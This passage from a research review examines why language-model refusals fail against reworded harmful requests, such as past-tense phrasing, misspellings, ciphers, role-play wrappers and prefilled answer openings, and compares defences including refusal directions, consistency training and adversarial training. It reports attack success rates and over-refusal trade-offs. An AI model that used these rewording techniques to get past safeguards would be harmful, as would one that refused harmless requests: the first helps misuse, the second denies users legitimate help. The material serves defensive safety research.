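| Cue words | Words and phrases that appeared in refused training requests | The more of these cues a rewording removes, the more often it works |
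| One internal direction | The strength of a single pattern of activity inside the model | The pattern is weak whenever a rewording works |
| First few tokens | The opening words of the answer | A rewording works by making a refusal opening less likely, and nothing later corrects it |
| Unusual tokens | Requests split into familiar tokens | Misspellings and codes work, but grammatical changes in common words don't |

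The accounts can overlap. A missing cue word could weaken the internal pattern, which could in turn make "I can't" a less likely opening.

### Cue words

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, approached this by studying over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. They took harmful training requests and had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part, so that a request to steal documents from a locked filing cabinet became one to retrieve them legally. Then they trained a version of Llama 3 without safeguards to refuse the originals. Its refusal rate on the harmless versions rose from 3.6% to 71.4%, although ordinary harmless examples carried most of the weight in training. The rate after training was lower, at 45.4%, for the versions whose wording differed most from the originals.

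So training had tied refusal to harmless features of the training requests. But the most distant versions also left out some of the content, so part of the fall may reflect a change of subject. Xue and colleagues didn't test whether a model fails to refuse a harmful request because those features are missing.

The cues that trigger a refusal can't all be alarming nouns. Putting a request in the past or future tense keeps nearly all its nouns, yet the past tense got past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals far more often than the future tense did. This difference is easier to explain if phrasing can also be a cue. Xue and colleagues count general appeals such as "Can you help me" among their triggers, and a question about how people once did something no longer sounds like an appeal for help.

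### One direction, or several

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) subtracted the average activation for 128 harmless instructions (*ν*) from the average for 128 harmful ones (*μ*) to get the difference, *r* = *μ* − *ν*. They calculated *r* at several layers and token positions and kept the version that controlled refusal best.

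They then removed the direction by replacing every activation *x* with *x* − *r̂*(*r̂*ᵀ*x*), where *r̂* is *r* scaled to length one. This subtracts the part of *x* that points along *r* and leaves the rest unchanged. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, the change sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding *r* made models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying it could be dangerous.

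These interventions show that the direction controls refusal, but not what triggers it. Arditi and colleagues say the direction's meaning is unclear and that it could represent harm or danger instead of refusal. They examined one jailbreak, an optimised string tested on a small Qwen model. The string reduced activity along the direction to the level of harmless requests, while a random string of the same length left it high. They tested no rewordings, so it is only a reasonable guess that a successful past-tense question also reduces this activity.

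A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), reports that 11 kinds of refusal have separate directions, but that steering a model along any of them has similar effects because they share a core. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that separated the direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal. Under some jailbreaks, the harmfulness signal remained while the refusal disappeared. A reworded request could therefore succeed either because the model doesn't detect the harm or because it detects the harm and answers anyway.

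Li and colleagues found that Llama3-8B still represents the harm in coded requests, but in later layers and less distinctly than for requests in plain English. They used probes, which are small classifiers that read a property off a model's activations. They trained the probes to tell harmful from harmless requests in plain English, then applied them to coded ones. In the middle layers, the probes scored about 99% on plain text and 80% on coded text, where 50% is chance. In the earliest layers, they scored at chance on coded text.

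The researchers then copied activations from the plain version of a harmful request into the model while it answered the coded version. In the harmless-only condition, this cut the harmful rate from 52% to 2%, so the model could still refuse in this setting if it received the right internal signal. But the copied activations may have carried the refusal itself along with the recognition of harm, so the result doesn't settle whether the recognition or the refusal was missing.

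Probes can also respond to a jailbreak's wording rather than to harmful content. A detector described in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), trained on plain harmful requests, flagged 78% of harmless prompts placed in a jailbreak template. Training it on such prompts reduced these false positives to zero, and it still caught every harmful prompt. Li and colleagues' probes are less open to this objection because they had to separate coded harmful requests from coded harmless ones.

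It also seems unlikely that a single mechanism explains all jailbreaks. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts on five open models, and trained probes to predict from the prompt alone whether an attack would succeed. On attack types included in their training, the probes were right at least 70% of the time, and over 80% on three of the models. On a type left out of training, they often did worse than guessing, except on one model with little safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features. The attacks may instead share a mechanism that the probes missed because they learned quirks of their training examples, but if one shared direction determined whether every attack succeeded, a probe should have found it easily.

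### The first few tokens

Another line of work traces the weakness to how the model begins its answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 2's chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time when given harmful requests. Making the base model, which has had no safety training, start its answers with a refusal phrase cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%, because text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect by changing only the first few words of an answer.

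Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base models' predictions at each position of a harmful answer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. When they supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models finished it more than half the time, compared with almost never without those tokens. This is probably because people who write example refusals for training hardly ever start them with half a harmful answer.

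This account explains why small disturbances can have such large effects. A rewording only has to change the first words of the response, and after that the model behaves much as if it had never had safety training. This fits Vega and colleagues' finding that asking again often gets past a refusal, and Lin and colleagues' finding that a single space just before the answer can do the same. But the account needs one of the others to explain why a past-tense question makes "I cannot" less likely in the first place.

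Newer methods suggest that the shallowness isn't inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between positions 20 and 100 of the answer, and made models more resistant to attacks that supply the answer's opening. Information about the harm also remains inside a model after it has started to answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that inserting the marker that normally introduces the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer brings out a clear internal signal of harm, which is much fainter in the answer's ordinary words.

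### Unusual tokens

Unusual tokens can be at most part of the explanation, because a past-tense question consists of ordinary tokens and worked far better against GPT-4o than typing errors did. The tokenisation account is more plausible for misspellings and ciphers, which break familiar words into fragments that rarely appear in refusal examples. It also fits the result that scattered typing errors worked better than a block of random characters beside an intact request. Even for misspellings, though, the evidence is ambiguous, because an error that breaks up a token also damages the word, and the model may identify the word less reliably.

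### A plausible mechanism that failed its test

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* that role-play and similar jailbreaks work because the text around the request, or wrapper, captures the model's attention. Attention lets a model draw on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. If tokens in the request draw heavily on the wrapper, they might pick up its compliant tone. The researchers called this wrapper leakage.

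They put AdvBench requests into four jailbreak wrappers and two harmless ones and ran them on three open models, keeping only the requests that each model refused without a wrapper. The jailbreak wrappers pulled attention away from the request, but by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused. Several other measures of attention also didn't distinguish the two outcomes. Arditi and colleagues had seen a similar shift of attention and taken it as part of how their string worked. The two findings are compatible, since Arditi and colleagues compared a string that worked with random strings, not successes with failures under the same attack. Still, the shift of attention now seems to accompany a jailbreak without deciding whether it succeeds.

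Gautam and colleagues next sampled 100 answers to a single wrapped request from each of three models. In Llama and Gemma, probes on activations from early in the answer could predict whether the model would comply. Because the prompt was identical every time, any difference in activations between runs must have come from words the model had already produced. The probes may therefore have detected little more than the answer's opening words, rather than a hidden decision. That would fit the first-few-tokens account.

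In a final experiment, the researchers switched off selected attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention. Fully removing the most important heads reduced compliance with harmful requests and left harmless behaviour nearly unchanged, but weakening them had small and inconsistent effects. Attention heads evidently matter, but not in the simple way the hypothesis proposed. Most of these wrappers add role-play to a request instead of rewording it, so the experiments provide little direct evidence about tense or spelling.

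### What evidence would separate the accounts

Most of the internal evidence comes from ciphers, wrappers and optimised strings, while the most puzzling failures involve ordinary English. A more decisive study would put the same harmful requests in the present, past and future tenses, use harmless questions in each tense as a control, and measure the harmfulness and refusal signals separately. If the harmfulness signal is weak when the model answers a harmful past-tense question, the model hasn't recognised the request as harmful. If that signal is strong but the refusal signal is weak, the model has recognised the harm, but this hasn't led it to refuse.

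Experiments also need to separate the effect of cue words from the effect of grammar. One set of requests could keep the present tense and replace the cue words with synonyms, and another could keep the words and change only the tense. The effect of tokens can be tested more cleanly, because the same string can usually be split into tokens in more than one way. If a model gave more harmful answers when an unchanged request was split in an unusual way, the cause couldn't be grammar, spelling or missing cues.

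One useful test would be to give harmful requests reworded in the past tense to a model whose safety training covers later parts of the answer as well as the opening. If the model starts to answer and then stops, the weakness was mostly in how it began its answer. If it keeps answering, the problem began when it read the request. Forcing the model to begin its answer with a refusal would prove little, because that makes even a base model safer.

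Li and colleagues taught Llama3-8B to refuse requests in one code and tested it in the same code, so their result can't show whether the model responds to what a request means or only to how it looks. A stronger test would teach the model to read several codes, teach it to refuse in only some of them, and see whether it also refuses in the rest. If it did, practice with varied forms would have taught it to respond to meaning rather than just to recognize more forms.

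## First view: wider training data closes the gap

Supporters of wider training data think refusals fail on reworded requests because refusal training included too few rewordings. In their view, the model can already interpret the reworded request and refuse the plain version, so training only has to extend that refusal to the reworded one. An experiment by Li and colleagues supports this. Adding refusals written in code to the training data made Llama3-8B much less likely to answer harmful coded requests.

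There is also some direct evidence of gaps in the training data. The developers of OLMo, a family of open models, publish their training data, so Xiao and colleagues could check how often style phrases from harmful requests, such as "create a list of", appear in it. The phrases that had helped a request succeed overlapped more with OLMo's training instructions than the phrases that hadn't. This is only a correlation, but one would expect it if a model had seen a phrase in thousands of harmless requests and hardly ever in a refused one.

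### Adding past-tense refusals

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried to fix the failure they had found by training a model to refuse past-tense requests. They picked 50 of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests at random, turned them into 394 past-tense questions, and paired every question with the same one-sentence refusal. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mix of these pairs and ordinary conversations. They attacked the new model with past-tense versions of the other 50 requests, again allowing twenty attempts each, and measured over-refusal on JailbreakBench's 100 matched harmless requests.

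| Share of refusals in the training mixture | Past-tense success (GPT-4 as judge) | Past-tense success (Llama-3 70B as judge) | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 47% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 0% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 61% |

When refusals made up 5% of the mixture, attack success fell from 74% to 0%, but over-refusal rose from 3% to 22%. Zero successes in 50 requests is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%, though chance can't explain a fall from 74%. All four mixtures contain the same 394 refusals and differ only in the number of ordinary conversations, from roughly 900 in the 30% mixture to 19,300 in the 2% mixture. The outcome therefore depends on the ratio of refusals to ordinary conversations, not just on whether the training data includes past-tense examples.

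Suppose a service receives 10,000 borderline harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, and each harmful request comes from someone willing to try twenty past-tense wordings. The original model would refuse 300 of the harmless requests and eventually answer 74 of the harmful ones. The 2% mixture would refuse 600 and answer 24, or six extra wrong refusals for each attack stopped. The 5% mixture would stop the remaining 24 attacks but add another 1,600 wrong refusals, or about 67 per attack. The 10% mixture would refuse 3,200 harmless requests and the 30% mixture 6,100, without stopping any more attacks.

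Whether 67 wrong refusals is too many depends on how serious the harm is. Most developers would probably accept that many to stop instructions for a weapon, but not to stop a fake product review. The number also depends on the mix of traffic, and would be under seven with 1,000 borderline requests for every 100 harmful ones.

The over-refusal figures may miss the harmless requests most at risk. Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't put the harmless test requests in the past tense, so the experiment can't show how often the new model would refuse a history student's questions. Such refusals could be a problem, because Xue and colleagues found that training ties refusal to harmless features of the refused requests.

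Supporters can reply that the training data were still too narrow, this time on the harmless side. The ordinary conversations came from a general collection, not one chosen to resemble harmful requests. Adding harmless questions about the past should teach the model to distinguish them from harmful ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also expect more data to improve the trade-off between attack success and over-refusal. They point out that even their 2% mixture beat Llama-3 8B on both measures, with 24% attack success against 27% and 6% over-refusal against 19%.

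The 50 test requests were new to the model, but the same program had put both them and the training requests into the past tense. The experiment therefore shows that learning to refuse past-tense questions on some subjects carries over to other subjects, but not whether the same training would help with misspellings or verse.

### Matching the style of new training material

Developers often fine-tune a finished model on their own data, which can weaken its safety training even when the data is harmless. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless instructions in a single style, such as lists or poems. The model then refused harmful requests less often in general, and the drop was largest for requests in the same style as the new data. Fine-tuning on a mix of styles weakened refusals the least, as supporters of wider training data would predict.

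The MIT team's remedy, SafeStyle, adds a few refused requests in the same style as the new training material. The team found that 50 were enough for 10,000 harmless examples. The table shows the percentage-point change in attack success when Llama-3.1-8B is given harmful requests in the style of its new training material.

| Style of new material | No safety examples | Safety examples in assorted styles | Safety examples in the same style |
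|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

For lists, assorted examples worked almost as well as matched ones, but for poems they left much of the damage unrepaired. Matched examples barely reduced quality. After training on poems, the model's score against GPT-4o on harmless poetry requests rose by 16.6 points with matched examples and 16.8 without them. But this comparison used everyday instructions, so it would provide little evidence about harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

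This study did test styles that were missing from the safety examples. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on news stories or legal documents and measured attack success across all six styles, only one of which matched the training. SafeStyle again did best, but it had little room to improve on safety examples in assorted styles. After fine-tuning on legal documents, attack success rose by an average of 56.3 points without safety examples and fell by 0.9 points with assorted ones. Assorted examples seem to protect fairly well in general, while matched ones seem to matter most for the style of the thousands of harmless examples used in fine-tuning.

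A developer could cover dozens of styles with fifty examples each. But the developer in this experiment knows which style to cover, because it is the style of the new material, while an attacker's wording is harder to predict.

### Consistency training

Writing an answer for every altered request takes work, and the answers go out of date when a developer changes its rules on what to refuse. Consistency training avoids both problems by using the model's own answer to the plain request. Researchers first used the method against sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied it to harmful requests and compared two versions.

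The first, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), works on the model's output:

1. Give the model a plain harmful request and save its refusal, *y*.
2. Alter the request in a way that gets the model to answer.
3. Train the model to produce *y* when it receives the altered request.

The loss is −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | altered request, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁), where *y*ₜ is the *t*-th token of the saved refusal. The formula is the same as in supervised fine-tuning, and only the source of *y* differs. Because the current model generates the refusals, they follow its current rules, and training doesn't pull it towards the behaviour of an older, weaker model.

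The second version, activation consistency training (ACT), works on the model's internal state before it starts to answer. For each layer *l* and token position *t*, let *h*(altered) be the activation that the model in training produces for the altered request, and *h*₀(plain) the activation that the original model produced for the plain one. The loss is the average of ‖*h*(altered) − *h*₀(plain)‖² over all layers and matching positions. Training changes only the first term. Li and colleagues restored refusals by manually copying activations from a plain request into a coded one, and ACT tries to make that effect permanent.

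The tokens in two prompts of different lengths don't naturally pair up, so Irpan and colleagues compared only the run of identical tokens at the end of both. This works when an attacker puts text in front of an intact request. But a request that is misspelt or reworded in the past tense may share little with the original beyond the marker that closes the prompt, which would leave ACT almost nothing to compare. BCT doesn't have this limit, because any two prompts can share an answer.

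### What consistency training achieved

Irpan and colleagues built their training data from harmful requests in HarmBench, adding role-play, extra strings, or a long list of harmless requests around the harmful one. These changes add text around a request instead of rewording it, so the results are only indirect evidence about changes to tense and spelling. The tests used two sets of jailbreak prompts, ClearHarm and WildGuardTest, and two sets of harmless prompts that look suspicious, XSTest and part of WildJailbreak. The table gives the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

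| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildGuardTest | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Fine-tuning on an older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Without extra training, an average of 57.5% of attacks succeeded across the tests and 93.8% of harmless prompts were answered. BCT lowered these averages to 5.7% and 75.5%, and ACT lowered them to 38.1% and 88.3%. On the imagined traffic of 10,000 borderline requests and 100 harmful ones, each tried once, BCT would stop about 52 attacks and add 1,830 wrong refusals, or roughly 35 per attack stopped. Training on the older model's answers would stop 45 attacks and add 875 wrong refusals, or roughly 19 per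 attack stopped. The large gain therefore seems to come more from training on altered requests at all than from using the model's own answers.

The tests used only 191 harmless prompts in total, so the over-refusal figures are imprecise. The increase in over-refusal also varied a lot between models. On Gemma 2 27B, BCT cut the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 71.3% to 3.5%, while the share of harmless prompts answered fell by less than three percentage points on each set. Irpan and colleagues left the usual examples of harmless requests that look harmful out of the training data so that they could compare the methods on their own. They expect that adding such examples would fix the over-refusal, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

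A later study failed to reproduce the gain. Gautam and colleagues applied BCT to five open models in 2026, and the average attack success rate on ClearHarm went from 35% to 36%. For one of the five, Gemma 3 27B, the rate went from 49% to 51%, whereas Irpan and colleagues had reported a fall from 76.4% to 11.0%. The different starting rates show that the two teams used different tests, and their training differed too. Gautam and colleagues had only 164 usable harmful requests for this model, and they trained a small set of added weights instead of the model's own. Either difference could explain the result, but it does show that BCT doesn't always work.

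A variant that matches attention patterns worked better, cutting the five-model average on ClearHarm from 35% to 27%. But it raised the rate for Qwen3-4B, which had refused almost everything, from 6% to 27%.

### Who chooses the changes, and what if the plain answer is wrong?

The main objection to consistency training is that people still decide what the model should ignore. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to choose the plain requests, the ways of altering them, and the filter for selecting pairs. If nobody thinks of verse, the training set won't include it. Their tests mixed jailbreaks used in training with new ones, but they don't report results for the two groups separately. The 2.9% on ClearHarm could therefore reflect broad protection, or very good protection against familiar attacks and weaker protection against new ones.

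A second problem is that neither loss contains information about harm. Both push the model towards its own plain answer, so if that answer is harmful, the model learns to give it more reliably. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They fine-tuned open models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including BCT and ACT.

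The results depended on which fault a model had learned. In models that had learned to exploit loopholes in how a task is scored, BCT cut that behaviour by 48.5 percentage points on average and ACT by 55.2. But in models that had learned to confirm users' wrong answers, sycophancy rose by 10.0 points under BCT and 18.8 under ACT. The rise under BCT is less certain, since it occurred in only about two-thirds of the 20 runs. Africa and Mani suggest that the scoring tricks were brittle and varied, whereas agreeing with the user is a simple policy that fits any prompt.

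They also gave the models a standard set of harmful requests and scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full and convincing help. After consistency training, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The consistency part of the training may not have caused this. The training material consisted of tasks such as arithmetic and financial advice and contained no refusals, and fine-tuning on harmless lists and poems also weakened refusals in Xiao and colleagues' experiments.

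Africa and Mani attribute their sycophancy result to the models they started with. Earlier work had applied BCT and ACT to normally trained models, whose plain answers are usually good, so the method spread good behaviour. Africa and Mani's models were sycophantic from the start, so the plain answers used as targets were often sycophantic too. Instruction training before the consistency stage also seems to protect a model. In Llama 3.1, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in the version without instruction training and hardly changed in the version with it.

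Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused in plain form. This prevents the training from teaching harmful answers, provided the judge sorts the requests correctly, but it also removes every request that the model fails to refuse in that form. Jordan's test showed that even the production models of late 2026 do not refuse some plainly worded harmful prompts. Where these are real failures, consistency training has no good answer to copy, so the developer needs ordinary refusal training first.

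### Training on the model's own attempts

BCT has another weakness because it trains on finished refusals. The model learns to continue a refusal that is already going well, but it gets no practice with the answers it would write when a jailbreak starts to work. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, New York University, May 2026) proposes a version that uses those answers. The method keeps a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training receives the altered request and writes an answer, *y*. The frozen copy receives the plain request and computes the probability of each token in *y*.

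For each token, the training signal is

δₜ = log *p*(*y*ₜ | altered request, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁) − log *p*₀(*y*ₜ | plain request, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* belongs to the model in training and *p*₀ to the frozen copy. Suppose the model opens with "Sure", to which it gives a probability of 60%, while the copy, looking at the plain request, gives that word 0.1%. Then δ is log 600, or about 6.4, and training makes "Sure" much less likely. If both find a token equally probable, δ is zero and the token needs no correction. Averaged over the model's own answers, the sum of these terms is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, and training lowers it. The model then writes fresh answers at the next step, so the corrections follow its current mistakes.

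A fixed set of role-play jailbreaks succeeded at most 4.1% of the time against models trained with BCT or the new method, OPCT. Han and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack, in which they trained a separate attacking model against each defended one and gave it up to 40 attempts at each of 83 requests it hadn't been trained on. The table also shows scores on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of advanced science, to check whether the models still worked.

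| Model | Adaptive attack success: untrained | BCT | OPCT | Science score: untrained | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% | 40.9% | 39.4% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% | 57.1% | 16.7% | 37.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 62.6% | 3.5% | 57.6% |

These attack rates come from the paper's detailed results. Its abstract and main text give somewhat different averages for BCT, but OPCT does better on the two Qwen models in every version. The tie on gpt-oss-20b is misleading because BCT evidently broke the model. Its score of 3.5% is far below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test, so its perfect record against attacks is weak evidence of safety.

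OPCT did less damage, but "minimal" understates it. Qwen3-8B lost 19 points on the science test and more than 21 on a mathematics test, where it scored barely higher than under BCT. Qwen3-4B kept its science score but followed precise instructions correctly 68.4% of the time, down from 84.3%.

The attack was adaptive but fairly similar to the training. The training jailbreaks and the fixed test all put the request inside a role or a story. The attacking model could write anything, but its examples were of the same kind, and it started practising from them. Han and colleagues held out the harmful subjects and included no ciphers or added gibberish. Their result is good evidence that OPCT withstands a determined attacker using role-play, but it doesn't yet show whether OPCT withstands one who switches to a different kind of change.

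### Does the lesson carry over to new changes?

Nobody can list every possible wording of a harmful request, so wider training data can close the gap only if each addition also protects against wordings it doesn't contain. The most direct evidence comes from Gautam and colleagues, who trained Gemma 3 27B against one kind of failure and tested it on others. Besides jailbreaks and sycophancy, they looked at frustration, in which a model's answers start to sound distressed after a user keeps rejecting them, and prefilling, in which an attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. Lower numbers are better throughout the table.

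| Trained against | Sycophancy (untrained = 1) | Jailbreak success | Frustration (0–10) | Extra compliance from prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| Jailbreaks, with BCT | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| Frustration, with BCT | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40 points |
| Sycophancy, matching internal activity | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |

Training a model against jailbreaks more than halved its sycophancy, although it had seen no examples of sycophancy. On the wider-data view, this is encouraging because both failures involve being swayed by misleading text around a question. Oddly, the same training did not make the model more resistant to jailbreaks.

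Training against frustration raised the jailbreak success rate from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues think it taught the model to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. Widening the training data to fix one problem can therefore make another worse, so a developer has to retest everything after each addition. These results all come from one model, and the pattern may differ in others.

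Two further experiments in the same study test new wordings more directly. In one, the researchers started with models that gave harmful advice whenever a particular standing instruction was present. They applied BCT using that exact instruction and fewer than 200 training pairs, then tested paraphrases and indirect versions of it. On advice about extreme sports, the original instruction drew bad answers 28.9 to 40.4% of the time before BCT. Afterwards, the rate was near zero for that instruction and at most 3% for any reworded version. The effect of training clearly extended beyond the wording used in it. This may have been an easy case, because the harmful behaviour had been added recently and was tied to one instruction.

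The other experiment showed a limit. A series of biographical facts placed before a question can make a model answer as the person they describe. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B on facts about one dictator and tested it on 44 people, 43 of whom were not in the training data. With BCT, the model stopped taking on any of the identities. But none of the consistency methods solved the problem when the facts came after the question. The training generalised to new people but not to a new position in the prompt, and that difference would have been hard to predict.

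Supporters of wider data can answer that this failure shows which examples to add next. The additions have also been small (394 past-tense questions in one case, 50 styled refusals in another), so a developer could add hundreds of such sets. Xiao and colleagues' results with assorted styles suggest that variety also gives some protection against styles not in the training data. But none of these experiments trained a model on several kinds of surface change, such as tense, spelling and verse, and then tested it on a kind left out, such as ciphers. Until one does, the case for wider data rests on known weaknesses, and finding the rest may require searching for inputs that make the current model fail.

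## Second view: training must search for the worst inputs

Supporters of adversarial training object that even a wide collection of rewordings consists mostly of inputs the model already handles. Suppose a model refuses 999 of every 1,000 random rewordings of a harmful request. It would look nearly perfect on an ordinary test, but someone who tried 1,000 independent rewordings would have a 63% chance of getting an answer. On this view, developers should search for the inputs that still get harmful answers and train on those. They should repeat the search after each round, because training changes which inputs succeed.

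*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes adversarial training from training on a fixed set of existing jailbreaks, because a fixed set doesn't adapt as the model improves.

### The min-max objective

Adversarial training comes from research on image classifiers. It tries to solve

min over *θ* of E [ max over *δ* in *T*(*x*) of *L*(*θ*; *x* + *δ*, *y*) ],

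where *x* is an input, *y* the right output, *θ* the model's parameters, and *L* a loss that is high when the model gets the answer wrong. *T*(*x*) is the set of changes the adversary may make to *x*, and E is the average over the training examples. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The inner step holds the model fixed and searches *T*(*x*) for the change *δ* that makes the loss as large as possible.
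2. The outer step holds that change fixed and adjusts *θ* to lower the loss on *x* + *δ*.

The inner step then repeats, because the adjusted model has different weak points. Data augmentation replaces the maximum with an average over changes chosen in advance.

For images, *T*(*x*) can be every picture whose pixels differ from the original by at most a small amount. Text has no agreed measure of a small change. Putting a request in the past tense can change several words without changing the meaning, but deleting the single word "not" reverses it. Most of the methods below differ in how they define *T*(*x*).

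The loss also changes for language models, since the attacker wants a particular harmful answer and not just any mistake. Let *y* be a refusal and *ŷ* the harmful answer. The inner step searches for the *δ* that makes *ŷ* most probable, and the outer step then minimises

−log *p*(*y* | *x* + *δ*) + log *p*(*ŷ* | *x* + *δ*).

The first term trains the model to give the refusal, and the second trains it to avoid the harmful answer. If the attacked model gives the refusal a probability of 1% and the harmful answer 20%, the loss is about 3.0. If those probabilities change to 90% and 0.1%, the loss falls to about −6.8. The second term can keep falling without limit as *ŷ* becomes less likely, so Xhonneux and colleagues cap both terms. A model could also do well on this loss by refusing everything, so developers usually add a third term that rewards normal answers to ordinary prompts.

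### What R2D2 learned from strings of one length

R2D2, the adversarially trained model that failed on 98% of past-tense requests, was trained using optimised strings for *T*(*x*) and GCG for the inner step. Optimising a single string can take hundreds of thousands of model evaluations, so the training procedure keeps a pool of strings and improves a few at a time against the current model.

All the training strings were 20 tokens long. To test whether the protection depended on that length, Vega and colleagues added random strings of 5 to 50 characters to harmful requests (25 characters is roughly 20 tokens). Protection grew somewhat when the strings were longer than those in training, but weakened as they got shorter. In image classifiers, by contrast, training usually protects only against changes no more extreme than those it used.

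Vega and colleagues then attached strings to 80 harmless prompts. R2D2 refused more of them as the strings got longer, up to about 25 characters, and many of its answers were the exact refusal sentence from its training. The researchers suspect that the model learned the shortcut of refusing whenever enough gibberish follows a request. This would explain both the one-way effect of length and the refusals of harmless prompts, but the shortcut wouldn't help against a past-tense question, which contains no gibberish. R2D2 must also have learned something else, because it became somewhat safer against scattered typing errors.

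Xhonneux and colleagues found a similar problem without any strings. They wrote 40 harmless queries, such as a request for a story, in the same grammatical style as HarmBench's harmful requests, and R2D2 often refused them. Earlier tests had missed this because they used the chat template when measuring safety but not when measuring usefulness.

### Searching over numbers instead of words

Before a language model does anything else with a token, it converts the token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In continuous adversarial training (CAT), the method that Xhonneux and colleagues propose, the inner step changes those numbers directly. It may add a vector *δ*ᵢ to the embedding of each token, provided that no *δ*ᵢ is longer than a limit *ε*. It starts from some *δ* and repeats the update

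*δ* ← *δ* + *α* · sign(∇ log *p*(*ŷ* | *x* + *δ*)),

where the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which the harmful answer becomes more likely and *α* is the step size. GCG can't move this way because there is nothing halfway between two tokens, so it has to try out many swaps. Finding one adversarial example with CAT took about 128 times less computation than with R2D2, and the whole training run took 299 times less.

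Training models to resist the altered embeddings also helped against real prompts, even though the embeddings usually don't correspond to any text. On small open models from five families, CAT and a variant of it sharply reduced the success of GCG, PAIR and a third automated attack, in the best cases to zero. But the tests used only 40 requests, and zero successes out of 40 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%.

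CAT still searches only inputs with the same number of tokens as the original request, each close to the original token. A past-tense question has some different words and often a different length, so CAT can help against it only if the protection extends well beyond the inputs it searched.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for the worst changes to the model's internal activations. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) split the model into an early part *f*, which turns the prompt *x* into activations, and a late part *g*, which turns those into an answer. The adversary adds a change *δ* of limited size to the activations, so the model computes *g*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*) instead of *g*(*f*(*x*)). In practice, they changed activations at four layers, and only at the prompt's tokens. Later layers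 tend to represent more abstract features, so a small change there might correspond to a large change in wording.

Their results on Llama-3 8B, averaged over three training runs, also allow a comparison of refusal training with and without a search.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
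| Attacker writes the answer's opening | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (optimised strings) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG (optimised strings) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many harmful examples plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

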